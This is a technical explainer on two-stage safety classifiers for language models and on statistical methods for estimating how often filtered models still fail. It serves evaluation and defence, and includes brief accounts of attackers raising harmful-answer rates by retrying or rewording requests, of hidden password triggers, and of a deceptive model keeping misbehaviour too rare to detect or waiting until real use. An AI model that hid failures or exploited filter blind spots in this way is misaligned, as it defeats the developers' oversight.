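The best-documented large two-stage filter is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. The stage that needs less compute is a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the response. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. The researchers estimate that, for open models of similar design, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

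When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and the response together. The final score combines the log-odds from both, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45.

In the month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would have refused about one in 18.

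The researchers compared four systems. Compute is relative to their re-creation of the 2025 design.

| System | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

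The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads everything, and an eighth as much as the earlier two-stage version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute for serving Claude Opus 4. Part of the saving came from replacing the single classifier with a newer one, which had already cut its compute to a third. The probe made a large difference because it uses so little compute. In the earlier two-stage version, the small classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. Because it read all the traffic and passed on only 10% of exchanges, it accounted for about 77% of that version's compute.

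The drop in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports an 87% fall by comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 classifiers added. The older figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the team rebuilt the older design with broader coverage, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore came before the probe was added, and the two-stage design mainly reduced the compute needed.

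It didn't obviously reduce the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the earlier two-stage version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 1.7, so the two systems may be equally robust.

### Errors that both stages share

The calculation for two-stage filters assumed that the classifiers make independent mistakes, so that their rates multiply. In an example from *Agentic Security* (2026) with a 5% base rate, adding a second judge raises precision from 14% to 57%. But two classifiers built from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and the paper warns that a single model with two prompts works as one slower detector.

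In the million-output example, the expensive classifier wrongly flags 1% of all harmless outputs. If those mistakes are concentrated among outputs that the cheap classifier also flags, precision falls quickly.

| Share of escalated harmless outputs that the expensive classifier blocks | Harmless outputs blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 500 | 66% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 28% |
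| 20% (all its false alarms are among them) | 9,990 | 9% |

In the last row, the cheap classifier still saves money but doesn't improve precision. Some overlap is almost certain, because harmless chemistry questions raise the score of any classifier built to detect chemical weapons content.

A system that blocks only what both classifiers flag lets through every bad output that either one misses, so it lets through fewer when their misses overlap than when they are independent. A system that combines the scores, as Anthropic's does, can still block an output if the more compute-intensive classifier scores it slightly below its threshold and the probe is confident. This helps only if the two don't miss the same outputs.

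Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute. They chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did almost as well.

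The correlation was measured on attempted attacks, so it provides little evidence about whether the two stages share false alarms on ordinary traffic. Both stages were also trained on the same generated data, and if that data leaves out a kind of failure, both may miss it. To check for shared false alarms, a developer can run the second-stage classifier on two samples of harmless outputs, one drawn at random and one drawn from those the first stage escalated. If it flags 1% of the random sample and 10% of the escalated one, the system will block ten times as many harmless outputs as the developer would expect from multiplying the two stages' false-alarm rates.

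## Estimating how often a filtered system still fails

The better a filter works, the harder it is to count the failures it misses. Suppose a generator fails in 0.1% of outputs and a filter catches 99% of those failures, so about one output in 100,000 is a failure that gets through. A developer who labels 20,000 outputs that passed the filter will find 0.2 failures on average, and will find none about four times out of five. Running the filter over known failures takes fewer labels, but it gives a reliable miss rate only if those failures are a fair sample of the generator's failures.

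### Redwood's weighted estimate

Redwood's injury filter failed so rarely that it had this problem. For the test where the first classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new sentences that the generator had written for randomly chosen stories. Two people labeled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.

Dividing the two misses by the number of sentences the classifier accepted can give the wrong rate. The real system keeps drawing sentences until one passes, so nearly every story ends up with an accepted sentence. In the test set, rejected sentences are not replaced, so it contains too few accepted sentences from stories where the filter rejects most attempts. Those are probably the violent stories, where a miss is most likely.

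For example, a system might receive 900 peaceful stories and 100 violent ones. Every sentence written for a peaceful story is harmless and passes the filter. For violent stories, the filter accepts one sentence in ten, and 1% of the accepted sentences contain an injury. Drawing one sentence per story gives 910 accepted sentences and an expected 0.1 injuries, a failure rate of 0.011%. The real system would deliver a sentence for all 1,000 stories. One of the 100 sentences for violent stories would be expected to contain an injury, so the real failure rate is 0.1%, about nine times as high.

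The researchers corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight of 1 / (the chance that the filter accepts a sentence for that story). The estimate is then

failure rate = total weight of accepted injurious sentences / total weight of all accepted sentences

In the example, sentences from violent stories get a weight of 10, and the estimate is 0.1%. The team found the acceptance chance for a story by having the generator write 100 more sentences for it and counting how many the classifier accepted. This takes computing time but no labels.

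| Training data | Injuries missed | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| Plus handwritten examples | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| Plus software-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the classifiers differ. The team would have needed about six million labeled outputs from each filtered system to reliably detect a drop from 3.0 to 2.2.

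The true uncertainty is probably even larger. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the test set. A resample can't contain a kind of failure that the test set lacks. The weights ranged from 1 to 100, and those of all accepted sentences should total about 100,000, so the first classifier's estimate of 3 failures per 100,000 means its two misses had a combined weight of only about three. One more miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 103 per 100,000.

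The labels add more doubt, because the researchers considered only one of those two misses clearly injurious. That sentence mentions a dead character, while the other contains the phrase "past life", which implies that somebody once died.

If a system refuses when the filter rejects an output, instead of sampling another, the developer can estimate the failure rate without these weights by dividing the number of bad outputs that pass the filter by the number of requests.

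### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A random sample of n outputs from a system with failure rate p gives an estimate with a relative error of about 1/√(np). Getting the error down to 10% takes

n = 100 / p

At Redwood's rate of three in 100,000, that is about 3.3 million labeled outputs. At one in a million, it is 100 million.

Importance sampling can reduce this number. Instead of oversampling suspicious outputs from a fixed pool, the developer draws outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, let Q(x) be the probability that the proposal writes it, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Adding up over all possible outputs,

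p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. The developer can therefore draw n outputs from the proposal and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x) / Q(x) over the failures

This is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

Suppose a model invents a citation once in a million outputs and a quotation nine times in a million, so its total failure rate is one in 100,000. If we sample from a proposal distribution that makes both failures 50,000 times as common, 5% of the outputs contain invented citations and 45% contain invented quotations. Half of the outputs are then failures, each with a weight of 1/50,000, and multiplying the two gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 outputs from the proposal,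 compared with ten million from the original model.

For a filtered system, h(x) should be 1 only for failures that the filter accepts, which makes the failure rate harder to estimate. If the filter catches 99.9% of failures, a proposal that produces failures half the time yields only one accepted failure per 2,000 outputs. With equal weights, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200,000 outputs. Roughly half of them would pass the filter and need labels, which is five times the running example's budget. The developer would do better with a proposal that favors outputs that both fail and pass the filter.

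### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

A proposal can fail often and still give a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose it invents citations in half of its outputs and quotations in one in a million, with a weight of 0.000002 for each invented citation and 9 for each invented quotation.

A batch of 1,000 outputs will almost always contain about 500 invented citations and no invented quotations, which gives an estimate of one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. Repeated batches give similar estimates, so the result looks reliable. About one batch in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, and its estimate jumps to 0.9%, or 900 times the true rate. The estimates still average to the true rate, but reducing the error to 10% would take about 81 million outputs, eight times as many as ordinary sampling.

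Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the error into two parts:

relative variance = (1 − r) / (n × r) + D / (n × r)

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and D measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original model's. D is zero if the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor, and about 400,000 in the bad example above. A developer can easily measure r but can't trust a measurement of D, because the sample misses the failures that contribute most to D.

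Long outputs make large weights more likely, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the proposal does, the weight is about 17,000.

One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the outputs from the original model and calculate the weights from the combined probabilities. No weight can then exceed 10, and the method needs at most about ten times as many outputs as ordinary sampling, however bad the proposal is.

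### Three meanings of "failure rate"

People use "failure rate" for three different quantities:

- The rate on one prompt is the share of the system's outputs to that prompt that are bad.
- The rate over a distribution of prompts is the average of those rates, which on real traffic is the base rate.
- The rate under attack is the chance that somebody who chooses the prompts gets a failure with a given amount of effort.

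The failure rate on a typical prompt, the average rate over all prompts, and an attacker's chance of success can differ enormously. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a system fail half the time, and all other prompts make it fail once in a billion outputs. The rate on a typical prompt is one in a billion, and the average over all prompts is about five in a million. An attacker who knows the bad prompt has a 97% chance of causing a failure within five tries.

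If a developer measured the failure rate perfectly on each of 1,000 random prompts, there would still be a 99% chance that the sample didn't include the bad prompt. The estimated average would then be about 5,000 times too low. Better sampling of outputs can't make up for testing too few prompts.

### Rare failures on one prompt

Most of the 2026 methods estimate the rate of bad outputs on a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why one output per prompt isn't enough. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, at least one response was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

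To make the proposal, the researchers weakened the pattern in a model's activations associated with refusing. To keep the importance weights from growing too large, they mixed the altered model with the original and let the original finish some responses. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about much rarer failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the study used a small language model to judge whether answers were harmful.

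Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of rarer events, down to one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalizing it for concentrating on a few ways of producing it. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known rates, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, at a rate between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation for training.

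The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than one in ten million. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure rate from a one-in-a-billion rate, but not to show that a fix halved the rate.

Their method also needs a training signal that points toward the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest rewarding any attempt to issue the delete command. This signal is too broad because many attempts would lack the permissions, but that only wastes samples. Too narrow a signal is more dangerous because the proposal may never learn to produce some forms of the failure, and those then have huge weights.

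Two other methods don't need a separate proposal model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a small story-writing model produced text that was very hard to read. Their method cuts a finished story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version based partly on its readability score. It repeats this many times, then corrects for the bias this selection introduced.

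Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, the method reached levels of difficulty that ordinary sampling had not found. Some of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times. Doubling the number of rewriting steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, and the researchers claim only that the estimates are probably the right order of magnitude.

The method works best with a score that changes gradually as the output gets closer to failure, such as readability, rather than a yes-or-no result, such as whether an agent deleted a database. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known rates, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

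Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead change which responses the model finishes. The original model starts many responses, each with an equal share of the total probability. At set points, the method groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total probability the same.

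Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look dangerous, so together they represent 1% of the probability. The method might continue 500 copies of them, each representing 0.002%, alongside 500 ordinary responses that share the other 99%. If 50 of the dangerous copies end in failure, they add 50 × 0.002%, or 0.1%, to the estimated failure rate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the responses, so a bad guess about which ones look dangerous makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method has little advantage over ordinary sampling when failures give no early warning. A developer who changes the definition of failure can reuse the same responses.

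### Rare failures across many prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem that much of this work addresses. They asked how often a model produces a particular output on inputs drawn from a known distribution, when that output is too rare to find by random sampling. Their models had only one to four layers and always chose the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings of several kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code.

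Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a model produces rare target tokens. The tokens had rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they established by running the model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. The best methods used importance sampling, which here meant sampling more heavily from inputs likely to produce the target.

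They also tried methods that don't have to find a failing input. One splits the model's activations on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This can turn 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test with a method called adaptive multilevel splitting. It replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones:

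p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and raises the threshold for how close the next ones must be. If the chance of passing each stage is one in ten, the chance of passing all nine is one in a billion.

Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting did better in most comparisons that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, while the recombination method did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare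 enough to release a model might reasonably prefer the score that penalizes underestimates heavily.

These results are hard to extend to a deployed system because the splitting method may create activations that don't correspond to any real text, and the tests covered only single tokens from tiny models. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that can't be used to certify a model as safe.

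In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a staged method called RARETRAP that needs only a model's responses. It turns random numbers into 40-token prompts, finds the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, and makes small changes to the numbers behind those prompts. The researchers measured two failures, very long responses and endless repetition, in ten open models, and also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for very long responses.

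In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most extreme tenth of responses had at least 878 tokens. Among prompts that passed this bar, the top tenth reached 1,719 tokens, and the top tenth after that reached 8,118. About a third of the last group reached the target of 20,000, so the estimated rate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 calls to the model, and ordinary sampling with that many calls would find about one such response on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 calls. In four configurations on open models, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling, but the researchers haven't validated estimates of much lower rates.

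RARETRAP's prompts are mostly unlike anything a user would write, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the rates don't describe deployment. The method uses a small language model's vocabulary to turn the numbers into text, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. RARETRAP is therefore better for comparing models on the same artificial prompts than for estimating a base rate.

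For real traffic, a developer can start from rates on individual prompts. Researchers at Anthropic developed this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each of a small set of prompts was to produce a failure, then used extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest rate among many more prompts. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher rate is

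1 − F(t)^n

If one prompt in 10,000 has a failure rate above 10%, a set of 10,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. A test set of 1,000 prompts would probably contain none, so the developer has to fit a curve to the highest rates observed and extend it. This works only if the highest rates follow the assumed curve and future prompts resemble the test prompts.

According to Angell and colleagues, the 2025 forecasts used the probability of a fixed, handwritten harmful response as a stand-in for all harmful responses. The researchers replaced this measure with importance sampling estimates on 7,725 rewritten requests. Estimates from a random 30% of these requests were good predictors of the worst rates in the other 70%. The test was easier than forecasting real traffic because rewrites of the same request could end up in both groups.

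### Failure under a determined attacker

None of these estimates gives the failure rate under attack, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts from traffic and can try the same prompt many times. If a prompt gets a bad output through the filter 0.1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Angell and colleagues found that even innocuous rewording of a request can drastically change how often a model gives harmful answers. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times, without asking it to look for weaknesses. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%. They confirmed by ordinary sampling that the rewrites with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

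The best evidence about how well a system withstands attackers still comes from having people or programs try to break it and recording how much effort each success took. For example, attacks by Redwood's contractors revealed a difference between classifiers that random testing could not detect. Such results apply only to the kinds of attack that were tried, and Wu and Hilton note that training against one kind of search generally gives weak protection against others.

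### Failures that no proposal will reach

Importance sampling can estimate how often a failure occurs only if the proposal produces that failure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret, random 20-character password. A proposal that changes how the model answers other prompts won't help, and a search over prompts has no feedback to show whether it's getting closer. Wu and Hilton tried extrapolating from activations because importance sampling is likely to give an estimate of zero in such cases, but nobody has shown that extrapolation would find a hidden trigger in a large model.

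A proposal can also miss failures that occur on ordinary prompts. For example, a model altered to refuse less often will comply with more harmful requests but may not invent more citations. Ziegler and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a deceptive model keeps its misbehavior too rare to appear in training or waits until its inputs show it is in real use. If the judge doesn't recognize a failure, every method counts it as harmless.

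Finding no failures is therefore weaker evidence of a low failure rate with importance sampling than with random sampling. The rule of three still puts an upper bound on the failure rate when a random sample contains no failures, but a failure-free sample from a proposal may give no useful bound, however large the sample, because the proposal may never produce the failures that the original model does.
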